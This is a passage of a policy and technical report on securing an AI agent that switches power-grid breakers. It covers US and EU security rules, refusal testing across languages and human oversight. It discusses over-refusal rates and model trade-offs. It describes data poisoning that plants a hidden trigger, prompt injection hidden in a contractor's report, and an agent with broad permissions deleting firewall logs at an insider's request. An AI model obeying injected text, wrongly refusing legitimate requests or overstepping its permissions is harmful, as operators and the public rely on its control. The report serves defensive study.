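- loss of integrity, when someone alters or destroys information
- loss of availability, when people can't use the system at the time they need it

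The rating is low if the loss would do limited harm to the agency's operations, its assets or individuals. It is moderate if the harm would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic, for example because someone could die. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the whole system takes the highest of its three ratings, much like the worst-score rule in the ARC framework.

A federal grid operator such as Bonneville might rate the three versions of the network tool as follows.

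| Version | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand forecaster | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Adviser on switching | Moderate | High | Low | High |
| Agent that switches | Moderate | High | High | High |

The agent's integrity rating is easy to justify, since a falsified command could energise a line that a crew is working on. The adviser's is debatable, because an engineer might notice a falsified proposal. FIPS 199 gives the similar example of a control system that distributes power to a military installation. Its initial ratings are low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability, but the managers raise confidentiality to moderate because an intruder could learn how the system itself works.

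The overall level selects a baseline, or starting list of controls. The controls come from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls and enhancements against hostile attacks, human errors, natural disasters and other threats. A companion document, SP 800-53B, puts 149 of them in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate one and 370 in the high one. The agency then tailors the list. For example, it may relax a control that only protects confidentiality if the system is at the high level solely because of integrity.

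Control AC-6, least privilege, requires an agency to give users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their tasks. It changes with the level like this:

| Baseline | What AC-6 requires |
| --- | --- |
| Low | Nothing, because AC-6 isn't in the baseline. The agency must still manage accounts and enforce whatever permissions it has granted. |
| Moderate | The basic rule and six enhancements: explicit authorisation for access to security functions, ordinary accounts for ordinary work, privileged accounts only for specified staff or roles, regular review of privileges, logs of privileged functions, and a block on those functions for everyone else |
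| High | All of the above, and privileged commands over a network only for compelling operational needs, with the reasons on record |

Most of the increase comes between the low and moderate levels. The high level adds only one control, but it matters a great deal for the switching agent, whose whole job is to send commands over a network. If the operator treats breaker commands as privileged, it has to document why the agent needs each type. However, NIST's glossary defines a privileged command as one that a human initiates, so the added control, read literally, doesn't cover an agent that acts on its own initiative.

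### NIST's overlays for AI

An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular technology or setting. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select and modify controls, add guidance for the people who implement them, and set values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST began a project to write overlays for AI in 2025 under the name COSAiS. In October 2026 it renamed the project COSIS, to comply with the executive order on "Super Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five use cases:

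- generative AI, such as an assistant based on a large language model
- predictive AI
- a single AI agent
- several agents working together
- the developers of AI systems

The most detailed text so far is an outline for predictive AI that NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. Its two example uses are predicting equipment failures from sensor data and screening job applicants. It works through 11 controls, five of which are already in the moderate baseline, and lists nearly 50 more as candidates. None of the 11 entries changes the wording of a requirement. One suggests a value for when organisations should scan for vulnerabilities (at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk), and the rest is explanation. For AC-6, the outline extends least privilege to AI agents and other non-human identities, and advises organisations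 to consider a separate, unshared identity for each training pipeline, each service that runs a model and each monitoring agent.

This kind of explanation helps a security team that already works with the catalogue. But the outline assumes a system rated moderate, and the switching agent is rated high. NIST has marked that assumption as open to revision. If NIST keeps it, an operator would have to combine the overlay with the high baseline and decide for itself how the additional controls apply to AI.

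The overlay for agents is also a long way off. NIST originally aimed to publish a first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the first two drafts, a general overview and the predictive AI volume, to the quarter ending in June 2026. On 20 October the outline was still the newest document on the project page, and no draft appears to have come out by early December. The agent volume is last in the planned order, and NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

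### What AI adds to ordinary security

An AI system runs on ordinary computers, so stolen passwords and unpatched software threaten it as they would any other system. Four further weaknesses come from the way AI systems learn and act.

Poisoned training data can give a model a flaw that its owner never intended. If the provider retrains the switching agent every three months on operating records, someone who can alter those records could teach it to treat a dangerous overload as normal. The usual defences are to restrict who can change the data, record where it came from, and test the model on data that arrived by another route. These work reasonably well for the operator's own records but are much less useful for the underlying language model, whose training data neither the operator nor the agent's provider can usually inspect. An attacker may also need to poison only a tiny share of the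 data. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes, although this trigger only made the models produce gibberish. A test will usually reveal such a flaw only if it includes the trigger.

The second weakness is that a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are stored in files, so anyone who can replace the files can replace the agent. A digital signature, which the system checks each time it loads the model, protects against this. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, goes further and recommends that agents prove cryptographically that they are running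 the expected code. But a signature only shows that the files are the ones the provider signed, not that they were sound at the time. It is also little help to an operator whose agent calls a model on someone else's servers.

Indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material the agent reads, is harder to defend against. That material may come from other people, as a contractor's maintenance report does. If the agent obeys the hidden instructions, the contractor, or whoever broke into the contractor's computer, can give orders to the control room through it. The agencies recommend filters, input checks, and a clear ranking of whose instructions take priority, but they describe strong input controls as only a partial remedy.

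NIST's outline suggests that software check incoming data for commands, much as it does for SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against this comparison in December 2025. Programmers can reliably stop SQL injection by keeping data and commands apart, but a language model takes in both as one stream of text, so the Centre thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Experiments support its caution. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, using attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

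Even a good filter gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If it stops 99% of hostile documents, and an attacker can submit 100 that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

The fourth weakness, excessive permissions, determines how much damage the other three can do. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company computers. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, even though the insider's don't. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. The defence is least privilege, with a fresh check at every request. This doesn't prevent misuse of permissions the agent needs, because a harmful command to a permitted switch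 looks just like a useful one. Permissions also tend to accumulate, because adding one is quick and few people go back to remove it.

Designing the switching agent to rely on the first three defences would be unwise. Permissions are a better place for most of the effort because they are ordinary software that engineers can verify.

### The European duty

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The defences must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. In the wording that the law firm activemind.legal reproduces, they must, where appropriate, include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

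- manipulation of the training data
- manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

Hidden instructions probably fall under the third item. Excessive permissions aren't on the list, but the general duty arguably covers them, because an attacker who exploits them is exploiting a vulnerability of the system. The insider in the patching example is harder to classify, because an employee with a valid account is not obviously an unauthorised third party.

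Article 15(5) has no equivalent of NIST's low, moderate and high baselines. A provider has to work out what is "appropriate" without a baseline, at least until the European standards bodies finish their cybersecurity standard. The provider could use NIST's high baseline as evidence of good practice, but this would not create a legal presumption of compliance.

Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), find several shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the Act's terms with those of machine learning research. Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidental and deliberate disturbances. The Act separates accidental faults, such as corrosion that makes a current sensor read too low, in Article 15(4) from attacks, such as an intruder causing the same error, in Article 15(5). The agent receives the same wrong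 number either way. Comparing it with a second sensor's reading helps against both, but an intruder may falsify the second sensor too.

Two general cybersecurity laws overlap with Article 15(5). The NIS2 directive of 2022 applies to organisations that run important services, including most electricity distributors. The network operator must manage its cyber risks, including those from suppliers such as the agent's provider. It must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

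The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 is aimed at manufacturers of hardware and software. Since September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 begins to apply to the switching agent. A high-risk AI system that meets the Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. This should help a provider that sells the agent as installed software, but may not help one that offers it only as an online service, because the Act mostly covers products.

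### Official advice on AI in control rooms

The most specific advice for a network operator is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published on 3 December 2025 with eight other bodies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The advice is voluntary.

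CISA and its partners use the Purdue model, which divides an industrial network into levels. Sensors and other field devices are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business systems at levels 4 and 5. The agencies say that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the lower levels. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments, and they advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

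In May 2026, the Australian agency and its partners, including CISA, released even stricter guidance on AI agents. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and testing methods mature. Using the switching agent goes against this advice. An operator in the EU could lawfully use it if the provider met the Act's requirements, but after an accident the operator would have to explain why it had ignored the published advice of several governments.

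The agencies also advise operators to ask vendors for a list of the software components in a product, including how it uses AI. Operators should find out where the models run and whether the product works without a constant internet connection. The contract should let the operator switch AI features off, which is easy to overlook when equipment comes with AI built in.

### Securing the switching agent

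Suppose the operator goes ahead anyway. Its network has 480,000 customers and 1,200 remotely controlled switches, each of which can cut off a different group of 400 customers.

The agent gets its own cryptographic identity instead of using the on-duty engineer's account. CISA and its partners advise operators to log the AI under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can later tell whether the AI, a person or another machine opened a breaker. Short-lived keys limit what a thief can do with a stolen one. A separate identity also lets the operator revoke the agent's access without locking out any staff.

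The agent gets permission to operate only the 300 switches its work involves, out of 1,200. An attacker who takes full control of the agent can therefore use it to cut off at most 120,000 customers. Software outside the model must check the agent's permissions at every command. If a crew starts work on a line at 10:00, the agent must immediately lose permission for the switches that could energise that line. A system that checked permissions only when the agent started up at 06:00 would still accept commands to operate them.

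*One-way data.* The agencies prefer designs in which the control network sends data out and no outside system has standing access to the network. The forecaster can work entirely this way, behind a device that physically passes data in only one direction. The adviser can too, if engineers enter the commands themselves. The agent needs a channel for sending commands into the network, but that channel can be very narrow. It might accept only a switch number, "open" or "close", and a time, so that no free text or program code can pass. One-way flow doesn't protect the agent from false readings or from instructions hidden in a report.

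*Limits outside the model.* A gateway between the agent and the breakers applies rules that the agent can't change, as the Australian agency and its partners recommend. One rule could limit the agent to ten switching actions every ten minutes. The agent's 500 actions a day average about 3.5 every ten minutes, so this limit leaves room for busy periods. An attacker could then cut off 4,000 customers in the first ten minutes instead of 120,000 at once, which gives engineers time to notice. The gateway should also enforce the interlock against energising an earthed line. The agent must not be able to write to the gateway's settings, its logs or the record of which lines have crews on them.

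*Manual operation.* An operator can cut off a compromised agent only if people can do its work. If an engineer needs ten minutes to plan, check and carry out each action, 500 actions a day would take about 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. An operator that has reduced its staff to four shifts a day could manage 192 actions, so it would need a list, drawn up in advance, of the switching that can wait.

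Many operators would probably struggle with this. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. This figure reflects respondents' own judgements, not the results of drills. The technology blog The IT Nerd (2026) summarises the November 2026 industry coalition report that cites the survey. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills, which could make the problem worse. The operator could counter this by running the network without the agent for perhaps one day a month, which would also show whether the list of work that can wait is realistic.

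### The cost of isolation

One objection to these controls is that they remove much of what makes the agent worth buying. An agent that can't read weather reports, contractors' messages or live data from neighbouring networks will make worse decisions. The strongest language models mostly run on their developers' servers, which a strictly isolated control room can't reach. A rate limit that is harmless in normal operation could slow the restoration of power after a storm, when fast switching is most valuable.

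One option is to divide the work between separate roles, such as the "Reader" and "Actuator" that the Australian agency and its partners suggest. The reader could study weather reports and messages but would have no access to switches. It would pass on only numbers in a fixed format, such as the expected wind speed in each district, and the actuator would never see the original text. A hostile document could still cause the reader to report a wrong wind speed, but it couldn't pass a command to the actuator. This preserves much of the benefit, but not all, because some useful information can't be put in a fixed format.

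The agencies also recommend starting with narrow permissions and widening them as evidence accumulates. This works better against accidental errors than against attacks, because a year without incidents may mean that the agent is reliable or only that nobody has tried to attack it yet. The operator should therefore also hire people to test it with simulated attacks.

Some critics would add that isolation is often weaker in practice than on paper. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010 although the plant had no internet connection. That attack took exceptional resources, which suggests that isolation at least makes an attack harder. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports attacks on hundreds of US water systems, mostly involving devices that should never have been on the internet. Many had default passwords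 or none, and were not separated from the rest of the network. Because those systems lacked isolation, the attacks are not evidence that it fails.

A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose direct switching saves €2 million a year more than advice alone, and a successful attack through the agent would cost €50 million. Isolation is then worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by more than

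2 ÷ 50 = 4 percentage points.

Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to settle the matter, and past figures may be too low. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert of 1 December 2026, reports numerous US incidents, some at critical infrastructure organisations, in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of their work. According to CISA, attackers still use the same techniques and target the same weaknesses, but these tools let them attack more organisations, faster.

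Strict isolation seems well justified for routine switching, where a delay of a few minutes does little harm, but the decision is harder during storms. The operator could let an engineer raise the agent's rate limit for a fixed period, such as two hours, but an attacker who knows about this arrangement may wait for a storm.

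## Limits on harmful output that hold across inputs

"Invariance of harmful outputs" is not a settled legal term, and the AI Act doesn't use it. In related technical usage, the analyst firm Securosis (2026) defines a security invariant as a statement about a system that always holds, and notes that AI makes this harder because identical inputs can produce different outputs. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) applies the word to models that judge other models' behaviour. Such a judge's verdict should change when a safety policy is made stricter or more lenient, but not when the policy is only reworded.

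As a control requirement, output invariance means that if a rule prohibits an output, nobody can obtain it by rewording the request, translating it, claiming a role or drawing out the conversation. A formula makes this more precise. Let *x* be a request for a prohibited output, *f* the model, and *T* the set of changes to a request that should not matter. *H* is a test that gives 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. Output invariance then requires

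*H*(*f*(*t*(*x*))) = 0 for every *t* in *T*.

For the switching agent, *x* might be an order to close the breaker that feeds a line under repair, and *t* might translate the order into Polish. The agent's command is *f*(*t*(*x*)), and *H* gives 1 if that command would energise the line.

Real models can only approximate a rule that no input may produce harmful output. Most generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply with the same request the next time. A realistic requirement therefore limits the probability of a harmful output. It also has to limit wrongful refusals, because a model that refuses everything would never produce a harmful output.

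The hard part is choosing *T*. Synonyms and translations clearly belong in it, but suppose someone adds "the crew has finished" to the order. The agent should energise the line if that is true and ignore the addition if it is false. The words are the same in both cases, so nobody can define *T* from wording alone.

### Testing by systematic variation

Metamorphic testing checks software when nobody knows the right answer in advance. The tester changes the input in a way that should affect the output predictably, then checks whether it does. For example, a program that calculates the straight-line distance between two towns should give the same figure when the tester swaps them. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collects 191 such relations between input changes and expected outputs for language tasks. For harmful output, the relation is that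 a model that refuses a request should also refuse its variants.

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, applied this to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5:

1. They took 97 harmful requests about self-harm, violence and discrimination from a public benchmark.
2. A program made small edits to them, such as paraphrases, which produced 1,836 variants.
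3. Both models answered the originals and the variants, and three automatic judges voted on whether each answer was a refusal.
4. Three people reviewed every case in which a model had apparently refused the original but complied with a variant.

One model refused 94 of the 97 originals and the other refused 93. The judges flagged 312 apparent failures among the variants, but the reviewers confirmed only 19. The developers' documents contain nine statements about refusal that this method could check, and those 19 failures still contradicted six of them.

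Most of the false alarms came from problems with *T* and *H*. The edits were supposed to preserve the harmful intent, and they did so in 89% of a sample of 150 variants but in only 28% of the 312 flagged cases. In about half of the flagged cases, the edit had changed the request so much that the model may have been right to answer. If *T* is too wide, the test counts correct answers as failures, and if it is too narrow, the test misses real failures.

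The reviewers also disagreed with many of the automatic judges' "compliant" labels. Other evidence suggests that *H* can depend on wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reworded a standard refusal and had Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, score the results. Average scores stayed high, but in the worst cases a reworded refusal scored almost one point below the original on a scale from 0 to 1. Human review is therefore hard to avoid, although Moshood and colleagues reviewed only the answers the judges had flagged and may have missed failures among the rest.

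### How much behaviour varies in practice

The effect of language on refusal varies widely between models. *LSR* (2026) reports that refusal of matched harmful requests fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of harmful requests in all nine language configurations, but that experiment used English, Spanish and Chinese, which are far better represented in training data than the West African languages.

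*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compares open models on 200 harmful requests in 60 languages. It also includes harmless requests with nearly the same wording, to measure how often each model refuses without good reason. The table gives four of the results.

| Model | Unsafe answers, English original | Unsafe answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
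| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

An English-only test would have rated Olmo and GPT-OSS equally safe. It would also have made Llama look less safe than it is in other languages, so English results can either overstate or understate a model's safety in other languages.

Researchers disagree about why the gap exists. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) presents evidence against the explanation that models don't understand harmful requests in less common languages. The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the models answered both. If that holds generally, developers may be able to close much of the gap without collecting huge amounts of text in every language. Part of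 the gap may also come from how refusals are measured. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a standard evaluator measured low refusal rates for unsafe requests in most of the ten African languages tested, while a purpose-built one measured higher rates, perhaps because it didn't cut off longer texts.

Even strong commercial models are less reliable in long conversations. The AI company Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on child safety and other subjects for its *System Card* (2026). When the model was given single harmful requests in seven languages, 99.90% of its responses were harmless. But it behaved appropriately throughout only 84% (±6 percentage points) of long conversations in which a simulated user gradually steered towards harm. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because if each response independently had a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 20 responses would go wrong only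 about 2% of the time. The long-conversation test also had more persistent users and different grading rules, but Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes loosened a limit it had already set.

These figures are for the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user writes to it. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, the 84% rose to 100%. A company that builds its own product on the model doesn't automatically get this protection, so the provider of a high-risk system should test the whole product rather than rely on the model developer's figures.

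### The cost in wrongly refused requests

Suppose a hospital's assistant receives 1,000 sensitive-sounding questions a day, ten of them harmful. At Olmo's rates in the table, it would give 1.4 unsafe answers a day and wrongly refuse about 46 harmless questions. At GPT-OSS's rates, it would give one unsafe answer every 25 days but wrongly refuse about 315 harmless questions a day. The stricter model would refuse roughly 200 more legitimate questions for each unsafe answer it avoided. That might be acceptable if the unsafe answers could help someone make a weapon, but unreasonable if they were only crude.

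The trade-off between safety and wrongful refusals isn't fixed, since Qwen matched GPT-OSS on safety in translation with about a ninth of the wrongful refusals. All the refusal figures are probably too high, because human raters agreed with the label for only 65% of the requests that Neuwinger and colleagues had labelled harmless. The results also depend on which requests are tested. Qwen refused 17.0% of the harmless requests in a second set.

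Commercial models show the trade-off too, at much lower rates. Across 16 policy areas, the consumer system prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful responses to single requests from 5.33% to 0.47% but raised wrongful refusals from zero to 0.34%. Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

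Models seem to refuse few ordinary professional questions. In *HealMed* (2026), which tested models on open medical questions in nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and the older GPT-4o 0.44%. GPT-4o's rate was highest in Zulu, at 2%. Low average rates can still hide inconsistent refusals. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) used 10,000 prompts in clusters of paraphrases and found that some models accepted one phrasing of a request but rejected a close paraphrase. A nurse who sees this happen will probably learn to keep rephrasing refused questions, and a safety control should not encourage that habit.

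### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a tester runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure probability is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%.

So the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a service that receives 10,000 prohibited requests a day could still produce ten harmful outputs daily.

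The bound is valid only if the trials are independent, and variants of one request usually aren't. Suppose the 3,000 trials are ten variants each of 300 base cases. If all ten variants of a case always succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run 300 trials, and the bound is about 3 ÷ 300 = 1%. When variants behave only partly alike, survey statisticians' rule of thumb is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per case and *ρ* measures how alike they behave.

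| Correlation *ρ* between variants of a case | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% |

A tester who finds no failures cannot estimate *ρ*, so the cautious choice is to assume it is high. Moshood and colleagues found that failures clustered. Their 19 confirmed failures came from 11 of 167 combinations of model and request, whereas failures scattered at random would have hit about 18. The failures made up about 0.6% of the variants whose originals the models had refused, but 6.6% of the combinations had at least one. A developer could truthfully publish either percentage as a failure rate, so a regulator should ask which one was used. A tester with a limited budget gains more confidence from new base cases than from more variants of old ones.

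Testing takes more runs because the model's answers vary randomly. A single trial will usually miss an input variant that draws a harmful answer 20% of the time, and a tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of catching it.

Even a very large test cannot prove that a limit holds for "every *t* in *T*", because *T* is practically infinite. The bound applies only to requests like those in the sample, and someone who wants a prohibited output will look for the exceptions. The provider also has to repeat the test after each update.

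### The EU ban on intimate and abuse material

The ninth and newest ban in the AI Act comes closer than the older ones to requiring limits on output that hold across inputs. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

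Under the enacted EU text, a provider breaches the ban if it intends its system to produce such material. A provider of a general image generator also breaches the ban if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and correct observed or reported misuse.

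This is a legal version of the formula. *T* consists of foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around the safeguards without significant technical modification. Rephrasing a prompt therefore falls within *T*, but rebuilding an open model to remove its safeguards probably doesn't. *H* is the legal definition of the material, which for intimate images excludes cartoonish depictions and unidentifiable people. "Reproducible" suggests that a single chance output isn't enough, but the Act gives no number. In the experiment by Moshood and colleagues, the variants that the judges flagged drew apparently compliant answers in about 80% of repeat runs. If an image generator failed that regularly, it would be hard to argue that the failures weren't reproducible.

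It is less clear how strict the safeguards must be. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. Under Recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. A small failure rate therefore seems tolerable, but the limit remains open. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

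Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on complaints. If an output filter examines only the finished image, its result can't depend on the language of the prompt or on what the user claimed. The filter can still misclassify images, but the provider only has to test it on images, which is much more manageable than testing every way of asking for one.

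Evidence about abuse material is hard to gather because producing it is normally a crime, even in a test. Recital 13 leaves room for legitimate red-teaming (simulated misuse to find weaknesses) where national law provides a defence, so what a provider can lawfully test may depend on the country. Deployers have a lighter duty than providers and breach the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of producing the material.

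### When the right answer depends on who asks

The main objection to output invariance is that the right answer often depends on who is asking. A toxicologist who asks for the lethal dose of a drug needs the number, while a person in crisis who asks the same question needs help. A security researcher looks for the same software flaws as an attacker. A model that ignores all context has to respond the same way to both people in each pair, so its response will be wrong for one of them.

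The ban on intimate material shows one way to resolve this. The same image can be lawful if the person in it consents, but a user typing "she agreed to this" doesn't prove consent. Recital 12 therefore expects providers of systems intended for intimate material to distribute them in a way that allows reliable collection and demonstration of consent. A claim may change the answer only if it has been verified. In the formula, the model becomes *f*(*x*, *c*), where *c* represents facts checked outside the conversation. Invariance then applies to changes in *x* as long as *c* stays the same.

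Models don't draw this distinction reliably on their own. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than its Opus 5 model did. For the most sensitive fields, Anthropic releases one model under two names. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic expects Fable's filters to keep blocking some harmless work.

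A provider can also set limits by task. Anthropic let everyone use Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities but kept blocking the same search in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. This limit requires no identity check, though it inconveniences defenders who have only the compiled version.

| Output | Sensible rule | What may change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child sexual abuse material | Fixed prohibition | Nothing a user can say or show, apart from narrow legal defences |
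| Realistic intimate image of a real person | Prohibition with an exception | Proof of that person's consent |
| Lethal doses of a medicine | Verified access for full detail | A login that the hospital issues to clinical staff |
| Vulnerabilities in compiled software | Verified access | Vetting by the provider |

Verified access can't prevent all misuse, because vetting confirms who someone is but can't show what they will do with the answer, and a thief can steal a login. It also favours people backed by institutions over independent researchers and doctors in small clinics, and a paramedic can't wait three days for approval. Fixed prohibitions are better where almost nobody has a legitimate need, or where one mistake would be catastrophic. Elsewhere verified access seems preferable, particularly in hospitals and control rooms, where the deployer already knows who has logged in and the extra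 check adds little work.

### The order to energise a line

For the switching agent, the limit is that no command may energise a line under repair, however anyone phrases the order. An engineer could name the line by its number or by the street it runs along, write in another language, or simply ask for supply to be restored to a district without mentioning the line. Testing the agent's refusals across all of these would take a lot of work. The interlock in the earlier calculation may fail on at most 0.05% of occasions. To show that the agent's own refusals meet the same target, the provider would need about

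3 ÷ 0.0005 = 6,000

independent cases without a failure, and ten phrasings each of 600 situations could fall well short of that.

Applying the limit to the command is much easier. The agent may operate 300 switches, and each command opens or closes one of them, so every possible order ends in one of 600 commands. The operator's gateway, which already blocks commands that would energise an earthed line, receives only the command, so rephrasing an order can't change the result. Engineers still can't test every state of the network, because the switches have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of positions, but they can verify the gateway's logic.

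The gateway depends on an accurate record of which lines are under repair. A sign-off from the crew's supervisor, made in a system that the agent can't write to, is the verified fact *c* and should release the line. The statement "The crew has finished" in an order must have no effect. If the supervisor forgets to sign off, the gateway will refuse a legitimate command and customers will stay without power, so the operator needs a quick way to reach the supervisor and correct the record.

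Some harmful outputs never pass through the gateway. If the agent can message crews and writes "line 7 is dead" when the line is live, a worker may touch the conductor even though no breaker has moved. The operator could bar the agent from writing such messages in its own words and have an ordinary program send them in a fixed form, filled in from sensors on the line.

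## Human confirmation of delegated actions

A gateway can only enforce rules that engineers thought of in advance. The switching agent could obey all of them and still cut power to a street on the coldest night of the year, or route power through a cable that the night shift knows is unreliable. The usual remedy is to have a person confirm the agent's actions. In the running example, an automatic checker that shares some of the agent's flaws lets 0.7 unsafe actions a day through to that person. How many the person stops depends on when each request arrives, what the person can see, and how many other requests are waiting.

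### Before, during or after the action

Human confirmation means that a person approves an action before the agent takes it. This differs from supervision, where the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and from review afterwards, where a person examines what the agent has already done.

If the agent wrongly decides to energise a line under repair, prior approval can prevent the accident, but a supervisor watching the agent almost certainly can't, because the breaker closes in a fraction of a second. Someone who reads the log the next morning can only find out what happened. If the agent overloads a cable that takes twenty minutes to overheat, a supervisor has time to intervene. Review afterwards is the best way to notice that the agent is wearing out a breaker by using it far too often, since no single action looks wrong.

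Singapore has published one of the more detailed frameworks for choosing between these arrangements. Its government launched the guidance in January 2026, and IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, is the revised version. It distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

| Level | When a person must approve |
| --- | --- |
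| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as any payment; the person can also pause the agent or take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit the actions later |

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches the form of oversight to the risk of the system. It recommends active human involvement for medium and high risks, and supervision for low ones. This is a reasonable starting point, but it gives each system only one form of oversight. The switching agent needs several because its actions vary widely in risk, from shifting a little load between two cables to energising a repaired line.

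### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act has no general rule that a person must approve a high-risk system's actions. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
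- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

An agent that operates switches on its own while an engineer watches could satisfy this list. There is a decent argument that it shouldn't always, because oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks and autonomy, and being able to override a command is little use if the command takes effect before anyone can read it. For actions like energising a repaired line, prior approval may be the only commensurate measure. But this is an interpretation, and a provider could reply that the interlock already deals with the danger.

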